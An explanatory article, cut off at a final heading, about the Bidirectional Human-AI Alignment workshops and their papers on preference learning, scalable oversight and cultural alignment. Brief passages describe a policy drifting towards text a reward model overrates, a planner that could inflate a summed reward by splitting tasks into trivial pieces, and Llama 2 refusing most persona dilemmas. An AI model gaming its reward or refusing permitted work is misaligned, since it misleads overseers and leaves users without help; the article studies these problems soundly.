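# Accepted papers and research themes of the Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment workshops at ICLR and CHI

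## The workshops, their framework and the papers they accepted

Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment (Bi-Align) is a series of academic workshops about how AI systems and people adjust to each other. In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to behave as people want. The Bi-Align organisers also use the word for helping people understand, question and live with AI, and they expect both kinds of alignment to continue for as long as anyone uses the systems.

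The series began in April 2025 with events at ICLR and CHI, and a workshop at CHI followed in April 2026. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the largest machine learning conferences. CHI is the main conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and designs systems to suit them.

### The events

The ICLR workshop took place in Singapore on Monday 28 April 2025. The programme page, ICLR's *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025), lists it in Pacific time as Sunday 27 April at 6 p.m., which was 9 a.m. on Monday in Singapore. Hua Shen, a computer scientist now at NYU Shanghai, initiated the workshop and organised it with 14 others from universities and companies. The programme included Been Kim's *Keynote 1* (2025) and a *Panel Discussion with Experts* (2025), whose members included the AI safety researcher Richard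 Ngo and the survey methodologist Frauke Kreuter.

The workshop received more than 100 submissions, according to *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' proposal for the following year's workshop at CHI. Reviewing must have been quick, because ICLR suggested 3 February 2025 as the submission date for all its workshops and required them to post their accepted papers by 5 March, about a month later.

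The 2025 CHI event, in Yokohama, was a special interest group, a session where conference attendees meet to discuss a topic. Its starting point, as Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, was that existing research had mostly treated alignment as static, one-way and centred on the AI. Over 100 people filled the room. The session was not a venue for papers, so the accepted papers come from the two workshops.

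For 2026 the organisers moved to a full workshop at CHI in Barcelona, with its own call for papers. CHI (2026) listed it for the afternoon of Wednesday 15 April, in two 90-minute sessions. Four of its eleven organisers had also run the ICLR workshop. The December 2025 proposal planned for 30 to 50 people in the room and scheduled keynotes by Lama Ahmad of OpenAI and Elizabeth Churchill of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Authors would share 20 minutes of short talks and have a 20-minute poster session. Group work would take 65 minutes, including an exercise in which teams outlined a new paper. The organisers also hoped to publish the accepted papers as a volume, a journal issue or online proceedings. The workshop itself may have differed from these plans.

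Some of the same organisers are leading a related workshop on dynamic alignment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, on 11 December 2026.

### Two directions of alignment

The idea behind the series comes from *Position*, a position paper that Shen and her co-authors first circulated in June 2024 and NeurIPS published the next year. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 400 papers from HCI, natural language processing, machine learning and other fields to see how researchers define alignment and what work they do under that term. They concluded that alignment consists of two connected processes, "aligning AI to humans" and "aligning humans to AI".

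Both directions of alignment arise when a parent with little money and a child with a nut allergy uses a chatbot to plan the week's dinners. Aligning the AI to the human means that the chatbot suggests cheap meals without nuts, and keeps doing so when the parent forgets to repeat the instruction. Aligning the human to the AI means that the parent learns where the chatbot fails. It may confidently recommend a sauce that contains almonds, so the parent learns to read the label, ask what a dish contains, and make some decisions without the chatbot.

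The two processes also affect each other. After some months, the family may come to like the kind of food the chatbot tends to suggest. Their choices then reflect the chatbot's suggestions as well as their own tastes, and a developer who trains the next version on those choices will partly be training it on the chatbot's own influence. In their CHI proposal, Shen and colleagues cite experimental evidence of this kind of influence from a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and others, which found that writing with an opinionated language model shifts the writer's views.

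The position paper groups the literature under four research questions, two for each direction. The two on the AI side are which values people hold and how they can specify them, and how developers can build those specifications into a system. The two on the human side are how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour in response to it.

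Shen and her co-authors report that the human side has had much less attention. They found gaps in the design of long-term interaction, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding between people and systems. The *Position* (2024) version adds two neglected topics, implicit feedback and auditing. Implicit feedback means the signals people give without meaning to, such as rewriting half of an answer before using it. Auditing means checking systems from outside for a range of social values.

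The size of the gap depends partly on vocabulary. HCI researchers studied explanation and people's trust in automation for decades, mostly without calling it alignment, so a review organised around that word will tend to undercount their work. The finding is most reliable for research labelled as alignment. It is easy to believe for that research because the best-known methods change the model rather than the person.

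The organisers' aim in "aligning humans to AI" is, in the words of their 2026 proposal, "empowering humans to critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems", though the phrase can sound like nearly the opposite, a demand that people bend to the machine. A harder problem is telling good adaptation from bad. A parent who now checks every label and a parent who has stopped checking because the chatbot is usually right have both adapted to it. The idea of mutual adjustment does not provide a standard for judging between them, so the framework needs one from elsewhere, such as a measure of whether people catch more of a system's errors.

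### How models learn from human judgements

Much of the work on aligning AI with people starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

The process begins when people see a prompt with two or more answers from a model and mark which they prefer. Developers use this preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. A proxy is needed because training requires scores for far more answers than people could judge.

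To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

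In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

Those comparisons can lose a good deal of what people wanted. A parent who prefers one menu to another has not said whether the reason was the price or the nuts. Comparisons can also hide disagreement. If half the judges prefer A and half prefer B, and the reward model does not distinguish between judges, the best it can do is score the two answers equally, although no judge thought them equal. In practice the reward model is also only approximate, so a language model that scores well on it may still not reflect people's underlying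 values. *PILAF* (2025), a paper at the ICLR workshop, starts from this last weakness and deals with how to choose which answers to show the human judges.

RLHF also belongs entirely to the first direction. It treats the judges' preferences as fixed measurements and has no step in which the judges learn anything about the model.

### From training methods to design

The 2025 ICLR call and the 2026 CHI call share the two-way framework but differ in the work requested. The table compares the topics in ICLR's workshop description with the four themes in Shen and colleagues' CHI proposal.

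| Concern | ICLR 2025 | CHI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Value specification | "Value-Centered Alignment Objectives": which values should guide alignment, such as fairness, agency and responsibility, and how to turn them into design |
| Means | Reinforcement learning, interactive learning, multi-task learning; human-in-the-loop frameworks; scalable methods for use after a model's initial training | "Developing Interfaces and Interactions for Alignment": interfaces, explanations and participatory methods that let people steer and criticise AI |
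| Evaluation and society | Evaluation for real-time adjustments; the effects on society of keeping AI aligned across diverse populations | "Evaluating Alignment and Societal Impacts": technical measures together with trust, collective well-being and economic impact |
| Change over time | AI systems that evolve as the world changes | "Dynamic Co-Evolution of Human-AI Futures": how people and AI can keep adapting to each other |

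Both columns include values, evaluation and society, but they differ mainly in the means of alignment. The ICLR description opens with training techniques, and people appear in it mostly as a source of feedback or as populations with different values. Nearly every question in the CHI themes involves a person who steers a system, objects to it, helps to design it or lives with its consequences. The CHI themes also broaden evaluation from whether an adjustment worked to what happened to the people around the system.

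The change between 2025 and 2026 at least partly reflects the different audiences. Machine-learning researchers go to ICLR and designers go to CHI, and the organisers wrote for each. Three workshops on alignment had run at machine-learning conferences in 2024, on pluralistic alignment, human feedback and representation alignment, but the organisers thought the HCI community had been "notably absent" from the discussion and wanted to fill that gap. They called the Barcelona event the HCI home of their second workshop and planned a machine-learning counterpart alongside it.

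The two calls also set different expectations about evidence. CHI's call invited position papers, posters and brief research notes, so a submission could present an argument or a design framework without testing it. ICLR also made room for very short papers in 2025, when it moved its "tiny papers" format into its workshops. An accepted paper at either workshop may therefore be anything from a new algorithm with experiments to a few pages of argument.

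### The accepted papers

The organisers published figures for submissions and attendance but not for acceptances. At least eight papers can be identified as accepted because their ICLR programme entry or their own header names the workshop. Five are from the Singapore workshop and three from the Barcelona workshop. They show the range of the work, but with more than 100 submissions to the ICLR workshop alone, they are too few to estimate each theme's share of the programme.

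Two of the Singapore papers concern learning from human feedback. One is *PILAF*. The other was the second oral talk, though it is slightly unclear which paper that was. The programme lists it as *Preference Optimization For Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), but the abstract there is about finding the unfamiliar examples that a reward model is likely to score incorrectly. The same abstract appears on another ICLR page under a title that fits it, *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, so the programme entry probably has the wrong title or the wrong abstract. Both titles concern preference optimisation, so the talk counts once under human feedback either way.

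Bravansky, Trhlík and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI cultural alignment*, argue against taking a culture's values ready-made from standard surveys. The remaining two Singapore papers deal with what people contribute when they interact with AI. *Bidirectional Alignment for Inclusive Narrative Generation* (2025), a tiny paper, argues for critical human readers when models write stories about marginalised communities. *Processing, Priming, Probing* (2025) looks at human interventions that could make explanations of AI more useful.

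All three Barcelona papers are about people using or steering a system:

- Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, work on language models for augmentative and alternative communication, the tools that help people who cannot easily speak or write.
- *The Triadic Loop* (2026) offers a framework for livestreams with an AI co-host.
- *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compares six interfaces for alignment work, on the argument that better algorithms will not be enough if the people who judge a model's outputs are overloaded.

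This split matches the move from training methods to design in the two calls, but with only three papers from Barcelona, it could easily be chance. The evidence that those three were accepted is also weaker. ICLR's website lists the Singapore papers, while the evidence for the Barcelona papers is their ACM headers, which are filled in by authors rather than workshop organisers. The header of *The Triadic Loop* still has the template's placeholder instead of an identification number. Still, authors are unlikely to name a small workshop falsely.

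ICLR's website marks some of the Singapore papers "Oral" and others "Poster". These labels describe the presentation format, and nothing in the programme indicates that an oral slot was an award. The workshop did have an award session, but ICLR's *Paper Award Announcement* (2025) lists its four presenters, not the winners.

The accepted papers are also a sample of a wider field. CHI listed 69 workshops for 2026, and several covered topics close to Bi-Align's, including human oversight of AI, AI across cultures, human expertise in red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), and the evaluation and auditing of language models. A researcher studying how people catch a model's mistakes could reasonably have submitted to any of these workshops.

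## The case for learning better from human feedback

The strongest argument for building alignment on human judgements is that each judgement is evidence about something the system did, and can cover cases that no rule-writer foresaw. A parent whose child has a nut allergy may not think to write "no satay" in the instructions, but will reject a satay dinner if the system suggests one.

The main alternative is to use another AI model as the judge, which is faster and cheaper. But that model's standards also come from human data, and it may apply them inconsistently. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that when GPT-4 repeatedly chose between the same two subtly different answers, its choices could split about evenly.

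If human judgements are the best evidence available but expensive, developers should use them well. They can choose which answers people compare, and they can collect new judgements when the old ones no longer cover what the model is doing. Three papers at the Singapore workshop propose ways to do this.

### Choosing which answers to compare

The current model usually writes both of the answers that a person compares. *PILAF*, by Yunzhen Feng and four colleagues at New York University and Meta, shows that this can misdirect training even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under that formula, every answer has a true reward, the score that would reproduce people's choices. Nobody can observe this reward, so developers fit an estimate, r, to the choices they have collected.

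The problem is that fitting works on percentages, which flatten out near 0 and 100, so score errors of the same size can affect training by different amounts. Suppose the estimated score gap is off by half a point for two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the true gap is 0.5 but the estimate is 0, which predicts a 50% preference instead of 62%. In the second, the true gap is 3.5 but the estimate is 4, which predicts 98.2% instead of 97.1%. The error on the first pair affects training about eleven times as much.

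The developers' real goal is a language model, or "policy", that gives answers with a high true reward and stays close to a reference policy, a frozen copy from before preference training. Both errors matter equally for that goal, so ordinary sampling gives training too little correction on lopsided pairs, where one answer's estimated reward is much higher than the other's.

PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback) compensates by changing which pairs people see. Feng and colleagues present it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a relative of RLHF that does without a separate reward model. In DPO the policy's own probabilities supply the score:

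r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference policy. β sets how strongly training discourages movement away from the reference policy. An answer's score is positive if training has made it more likely.

PILAF uses two altered versions of the current policy:

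π⁺(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^(r(x, y))

π⁻(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^(−r(x, y))

The sign ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1. The π⁺ version exaggerates the changes training has made so far, while π⁻ moves back towards the reference. For about half the prompts, chosen at random, PILAF draws one answer from π⁺ and the other from π⁻, and for the rest it draws both from the current policy as usual. A person picks the better answer, training updates the policy, and the process repeats.

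The table shows the rule applied to three possible dinners, with β = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The reference and current probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Reference policy | Current policy | π⁺ | π⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry | 25% | 50% | 73% | 25% |
| Omelette | 25% | 25% | 18% | 25% |
| Satay noodles | 50% | 25% | 9% | 50% |

Training has doubled the curry's probability, so its weight under π⁺ is 50 × 2 = 100. The omelette's weight is 25 × 1 = 25, and the noodles' is 25 × ½ = 12.5. Dividing each by the total, 137.5, gives the percentages in the π⁺ column. For π⁻ we divide by the ratios instead of multiplying, which restores the reference policy when β = 1.

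Under ordinary sampling, a person would compare curry with noodles 25% of the time. PILAF raises this to about 32% and reduces pairs showing the same dinner twice from 38% to 32%. The extra comparisons involve the answers on which training has changed the policy most, so people get more chances to confirm or reverse that change.

Feng and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, which would give the curry a probability of 53% under π⁺ and 47% under π⁻. This difference is small, but PILAF applies the rule to every token (a word or part of a word) that the language model writes, so the shifts can build up over a long answer.

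The theory covers a slightly different version, with a weighted coin and weighted prompts. Compared with ordinary sampling, this version boosts a pair with an estimated gap of 4 about fourteen times as much as a pair with no gap, which roughly offsets the flattening. Feng and colleagues prove that fitting people's choices then moves the policy in the direction that raises the true objective fastest, apart from a second-order error. That error is small when the estimated gaps are close to the true gaps, but its upper bound grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

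They also prove that, with enough data, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters expresses the true reward exactly. Their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and 161,000 training prompts, a scale at which the bound guarantees very little. The theory is better read as a reason to expect the method to help than as a guarantee for any particular model.

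For the experiments, they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful answer. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, stood in for the human judges. They tested PILAF against three other ways of choosing pairs:

- ordinary sampling, with both answers from the current policy
- best-of-N, which draws eight answers and shows the judge the two that the policy itself scores highest and lowest
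- a hybrid with one answer from the current policy and one from the reference.

The policy answered all the prompts before each round of training in the "batch" setting and received new labels at every step in the "online" setting. The overall score is the reward minus 0.1 times the distance from the reference policy. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Method | Batch: reward | Batch: distance | Batch: overall | Online: reward | Online: distance | Online: overall |
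|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-N | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the best reward and overall score in both settings, though another method stayed closer to the reference model each time. In the batch setting, its reward was 0.36 points higher than that of ordinary sampling. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with that lead would win about 59% of comparisons. PILAF also matched the other methods' final rewards with around 40% less training, which saves both labels and computation. Generating each pair takes 50% more computation than ordinary sampling but requires the same number of judgements.

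These savings would be useful if they carried over to people, but the experiments cannot show that they do because the judge was simulated. It had one fixed reward and chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, exactly as the theory assumes, and it also graded the finished models. Feng and colleagues call for tests with real human labels.

Their analysis also shows why a simple rule for picking pairs isn't enough. A choice is most informative when the two answers are about equally good, but the answers must also differ in ways that teach the model something. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Active Reward Modeling* and favour moderate differences in reward. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* that close, ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO training and make the model generalise worse when the reference policy fits people's preferences badly.

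### Asking again about unfamiliar answers

PILAF makes better use of each request for feedback. The other oral paper on human feedback, *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, is about when to make another request. The workshop programme gives the wrong title for it, but the bibliography ML Anthology lists it among Bi-Align's papers, which confirms that the workshop accepted it. Pragya Srivastava and three co-authors also presented it as a poster at another ICLR workshop that year, on uncertainty and hallucination.

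A policy in training may drift towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If the reward model overrates them and nobody updates it, training will reinforce the mistake.

Srivastava and colleagues use an "energy score" to find answers that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Researchers first developed the score for classifiers, as in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) adapts it to a reward model comparing two answers, A and B:

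energy = −log(e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B)))

If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, the energy is about −2.3. If it scores them −3 and −4, the energy is about 2.7. High energy means that neither answer got a high score, which the method treats as a sign of unfamiliarity.

High energy is an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. Two satay dinners might both get low scores because the reward model has correctly learned that nuts are dangerous to this child, and they would still look unfamiliar. The absolute level of the scores is also partly arbitrary. Adding ten points to both answers lowers the energy by ten but doesn't change the Bradley–Terry prediction, which depends only on the gap between them. Classifier outputs can be shifted in the same way, and the energy score works well on them in practice, so this is more a reason to test it on reward models than to reject it.

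After flagging the likely misjudgements, the method sends a selection of them to an "oracle", a trusted source of judgements. It uses the answers to update both the reward model and the policy, then repeats this as the policy changes. This reduces the feedback needed because nobody has to relabel the cases the reward model probably handles well.

Srivastava and colleagues report that the policy improved on LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard language-model tests, and that the reward model improved on RewardBench, which checks whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The abstract for the other workshop reports a gain on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, instead of LM Eval Harness. Neither abstract gives the size of the gains, so this is much weaker evidence than PILAF's tables. The RewardBench improvement is more relevant because it bears directly on whether fresh feedback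 corrected the reward model's judgement.

### Judging the parts of a task too hard to judge whole

Choosing comparisons well does not help if people cannot tell which answer is better. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. The Lamarr Institute, where three of the four authors work, lists the paper as published at the Bi-Align workshop, which makes it a sixth identifiable paper from the Singapore workshop.

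Mai and colleagues want to solve the problem of scalable oversight, which here means guiding systems that surpass their human judges, together with the problem that people's values change. In an existing approach called recursive reward modelling, people align a first AI, which helps to align a stronger one, and so on. Mai and colleagues object that people drop out after the first round, so the process can't take account of later changes in their values.

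Their framework has a strong "planner" and a second AI of roughly human ability that stands in for people. It runs in a loop:

1. People regularly realign the human-level AI on tasks that they can judge themselves.
2. The planner breaks a hard task into subtasks.
3. The human-level AI solves each subtask and judges the solution.
4. The planner combines the solutions, and an automatic checker tests whether the result is correct.
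5. Reinforcement learning rewards the planner for a correct result and for the judge's scores on the parts.

If people's values change, the developers update the human-level AI, and its new judgements affect how the planner learns. This design is appealing because people never have to judge anything beyond their ability, but their feedback still influences the strongest system.

All of this depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that a planner trained on well-aligned parts will also combine them in a well-aligned way. In their example of how this could fail, an agent has to book a restaurant that suits a whole group. It has three sound subtasks: ask someone's preferences, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. Done in that order, they produce one booking. But the agent could also book every restaurant that anyone mentions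 and look for the overlap afterwards, which would mean up to twelve reservations if four friends each named three places.

Medicine gives a more serious counterexample. Suppose one subtask is to treat a patient's headache and another is to treat the same patient's cold. The planner gets the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for the first and a cold remedy containing the same amount for the second. A judge who reviewed each recommendation separately could approve both, but a patient who followed both would take twice the safe maximum.

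This disproves the idea that good parts always make a good whole, but Mai and colleagues expect that idea to hold only "to some extent" and want researchers to measure how far. As one test, they suggest training a planner with non-experts' feedback on the parts of specialist tasks and then evaluating it.

They also offer three remedies. The first is to limit how the planner may combine parts. A ban on nested loops would have prevented the twelve reservations but not the paracetamol overdose. The second is to keep subtasks near the limit of human ability, because very simple ones leave more of the difficulty to the combining step. The third is to have the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole solution, which could catch the overdose if the summary listed the ingredients.

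The reward as written could work against the second remedy. It adds up the judge's scores for all the subtasks, so if those scores are positive, a planner could raise its total by splitting a task into many trivial pieces. Averaging the scores would remove that incentive. The paper is a research plan without experiments, and a first experiment should test for problems like this.

### When the feedback itself is the problem

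All three proposals rely on a source of sound judgements, whether a person, an oracle or an AI aligned to people. Yeh and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much effort into algorithms and too little into checking that source. Their paper appeared at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, not at Bi-Align.

Three members of their lab relabelled 160 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied PILAF's prompts, this time with the options "both are good" and "both are bad". In 25% of cases, the majority preferred the answer that the original judge had rejected. In another 25%, the majority thought both answers were bad. In one conversation about date ideas, the user says board games are a great idea and asks for other activities. The original judge chose an answer that kept talking about board games over one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

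Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the disagreements among the three relabellers to different thresholds, such as how harmful an answer must be before it counts as bad. Another 29% came from different criteria, such as whether a quick answer is better than a clarifying question. Subjective questions accounted for 28%, and clear labelling errors for only 2%.

The study is small, and all three relabellers were specialists from one lab. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so their labels can't be treated as ground truth. However, a separate automated analysis supports the main finding. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports substantial noise in HH-RLHF and better alignment after removing the labels it identified as wrong.

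None of the three Bi-Align papers does much about unreliable labels. The Bradley–Terry model behind PILAF allows for random mistakes but cannot record that both answers are bad. Some of the bad labels may even have affected PILAF's experiments, because Feng and colleagues trained their reference policy on answers that HH-RLHF's judges preferred. The outlier method relies on the oracle to correct the reward model, so a careless oracle would pass its errors to both models. Mai and colleagues assume that their human-level judge is consistent.

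Context is a harder problem, since a sincere label can still be wrong for someone else. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a visitor who wants more things to do in San Diego. One answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other suggests shopping and craft beer, and the better one depends on who is asking. None of the three papers supplies that information. Splitting up tasks could leave judges with even less context, because a judge who sees only "book this table" does not know that the agent has already booked eleven others.

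The papers deal better with changing values. Yeh and colleagues point out that a preference dataset records judgements from one period, and that ideas about inclusivity, for example, may shift after people have labelled it. They do not measure how fast this happens, so it is hard to say how often developers would need to collect new judgements. PILAF gathers new labels during training but treats the true reward as fixed. Only Mai and colleagues design for changing values, by realigning the human-level AI at regular intervals.

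The outlier method would help when people's values change as new topics or new kinds of answers appear. It would miss a change of mind about familiar topics and answers, because the reward model would give the same answers the same scores as before and the energy would not change. Yeh and colleagues suggest giving people a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, so that developers can detect such a change and know when to ask for more feedback.

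## The case for eliciting values by person, culture and context

If 70% of people prefer the Legoland answer to the craft beer one in Yeh and colleagues' San Diego example, a chatbot trained on their choices will tend to recommend Legoland even to those who prefer craft beer. Collecting more comparisons only measures the 70% more precisely, so it won't help the craft beer drinkers.

Supporters of pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent differing values instead of averaging them into one standard, argue that there is no single set of human values for a model to learn. What people want from an AI system depends on who they are and what the system is for. Taylor Sorensen, who wrote a 2025 doctoral dissertation on the subject, points out that values vary within individuals as well as between them. The same person may want a chatbot to be blunt about an essay and gentle about a bereavement.

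*ValueCompass* (Shen et al., 2025), a study from outside the workshops, compared the values of five language models with those of 112 people from seven countries in four settings: collaborative writing, education, the public sector and healthcare. Values shifted from one setting to another. People and models also differed, for example on national security, which people prioritised and models often rejected. The study averaged 16 people per country, too few to describe any national culture, but it does support the point that values vary by setting.

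### Asking which values matter for each system

Developers who want a model to suit a culture often check whether its answers to a large opinion survey, such as Pew's international polls, match those of people in each country. In a paper accepted at the Singapore workshop, Bravansky and colleagues argue that this approach misses much of what matters.

Part of their criticism is about surveys in general. People in two countries may name the same value and act on it very differently, and well-known frameworks such as Geert Hofstede's, which scores countries on dimensions like individualism, often oversimplify. On AI specifically, they cite studies in which marginalised communities sometimes put unexpected trust in medical AI, and others in which national attitudes to military AI diverged sharply. General questions about family or religion would probably not predict either result.

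They then ran a case study to see whether a model's match with survey answers depends on how people put the question. They took 72 two-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. They told GPT-4o to respond as someone from the US, China, Japan or India would, and asked in three ways:

- choose an option without explaining
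- reason first, then choose
- give an opinion in one of ten everyday scenarios, such as a social media post or a radio interview.

Each method produced 100 responses per country and question. GPT-4 classified the longer responses by which side they took, and a manual check of 50 from each setting found the classifications 98% accurate.

The "Wasserstein similarity" score compares the split in the model's answers with the split in people's. The usual definition for a question with two options is one minus the difference between the proportions of people's and the model's answers that choose the first option. If 60% of Japanese respondents chose the first option and the model chose it 90% of the time, the score would be 0.70.

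| Country | Choice only | Reasoning first | Scenarios | Scenario responses with no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

In all four countries, the match was best when the model reasoned first and worst when it chose without explanation. The differences are modest, and the confidence intervals for those two methods overlap in every country. All three methods used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might still show a reliable effect, but the paper does not report one. The scenario scores leave out about a third of the responses because they took no side, but taking no side may be how the model normally behaves.

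Reasoning first may also have raised GPT-4o's score simply by making its answers more varied. Suppose 60% of people in a country choose the first option. A model that always chooses it scores 0.60, and a model that chooses it 80% of the time scores 0.80, without having any more information about the country.

The case study therefore supports the narrow claim that the way of asking can change how well one 2024 model appears to match a survey. It does not test the broader claim that people's values depend on the AI system in question, because it involved no human participants and compared the model with the kind of survey the paper criticises. The evidence for the broader claim comes from the studies the paper cites and from *ValueCompass*. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only one model, one task and one theory of culture.

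Newer models may be better at cultural alignment, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared three model families with survey data in four languages and found no consistent relationship between a model's language ability and its cultural alignment.

Bravansky and colleagues propose that developers find out which cultural values matter most for each system, then align the system through forms of interaction that its users help to shape. They do not set out a procedure. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a project outside the workshops, shows how much work one could involve. The researchers spent two years with 30 community organisations building a dataset for AI-generated images of public spaces. The communities defined 634 concepts, which the researchers organised into six criteria, and the dataset contains 37,710 comparisons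 of images. One criterion was "invitingness", which a general values survey would be unlikely to identify.

Even so, many of the ratings were neutral, and Mushkani and colleagues concluded that the communities' values were varied and often ambiguous. People may also struggle to say what they value. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) describes values as abstract and tacit, and suggests that users often notice a conflict with their values only when a system's behaviour causes one.

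### Using a model to stand in for a group

A much cheaper alternative is to give a model a persona and ask it what such a person would choose. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared such answers with the choices of real people. ML Anthology lists the paper among those from Bi-Align.

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas varied nine factors: the number of characters, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, whether they were obeying the law, whether they were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to change course. Each factor gets a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. If people spare the younger character 75% of the time and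 the older one 25%, the score for age is 0.5.

Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 dilemmas and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2. Each model answered first without a persona and then with 14 personas, in opposing pairs for age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture. A typical persona prompt told the model in one line that it was a conservative person, then instructed it to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities.

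To compare two sets of choices, they calculated the distance between their nine scores:

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²)

Here a₁ to a₉ are one persona or group's scores and b₁ to b₉ are the other's. A distance of 0.48 could mean a gap of 0.48 on one factor and none on the rest, or a gap of 0.16 on all nine.

Among people, age and gender made the most difference and politics made little. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, while most other pairs were fairly close. The other two models also shifted sharply with politics, and shifted more than GPT-4o on all the other pairs.

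The same formula gives the distance between each persona and the real people it was supposed to resemble. Without a persona, GPT-4o's distance from participants as a whole was 0.852. With an older persona, its distance from older participants was lower, at 0.707, but with a progressive persona, its distance from progressive participants was 1.160, the largest distance for any of its 14 personas. Eight of the 14 left GPT-4o further from the matching group than it had been from participants as a whole. Personas helped GPT-3.5 more. Its distance without a persona was 1.015, and 13 of the 14 brought it closer.

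The Llama 2 results are much less reliable because that model often refused to choose. It gave a clear answer to 93% of the dilemmas without a persona but only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a religious person. GPT-4o gave a clear answer about 90% of the time or more with every persona.

Kim and colleagues relate the political results to "partisan sorting", the political science term for how people's politics line up with their other social identities. In the models, a political label had a similar effect on judgements that are not obviously political. When the car had to hit one of two people of different social status, such as an executive or a homeless person, GPT-4o with a conservative persona tended to spare the person of higher status. With a progressive persona, it tended to spare the person of lower status, the reverse of its preference without a persona. Real conservatives and progressives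 both leaned, on average, towards sparing the person of higher status.

On politics, the persona prompt produced answers closer to a stereotype of partisans than a measurement of their views. GPT-4o had presumably learned from text in which the two sides argue about status and authority, and it reproduced that disagreement on a question where real partisans differ little. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because many human participants placed themselves near the middle of a sliding political scale, while the prompts gave the model only the two ends.

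Other personas did better. The "Eastern" persona brought GPT-4o closer to the matching group, at 0.717, although that label covers Japanese, Indian, Saudi and seven other identities. A persona prompt shows what a model associates with a label. Developers can check whether that association is accurate only by asking people in the group the same questions, which makes the persona less necessary. The same uncertainty about accuracy applies to GPT-4o's answers as "someone from Japan" in Bravansky and colleagues' case study.

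### Learning from individuals

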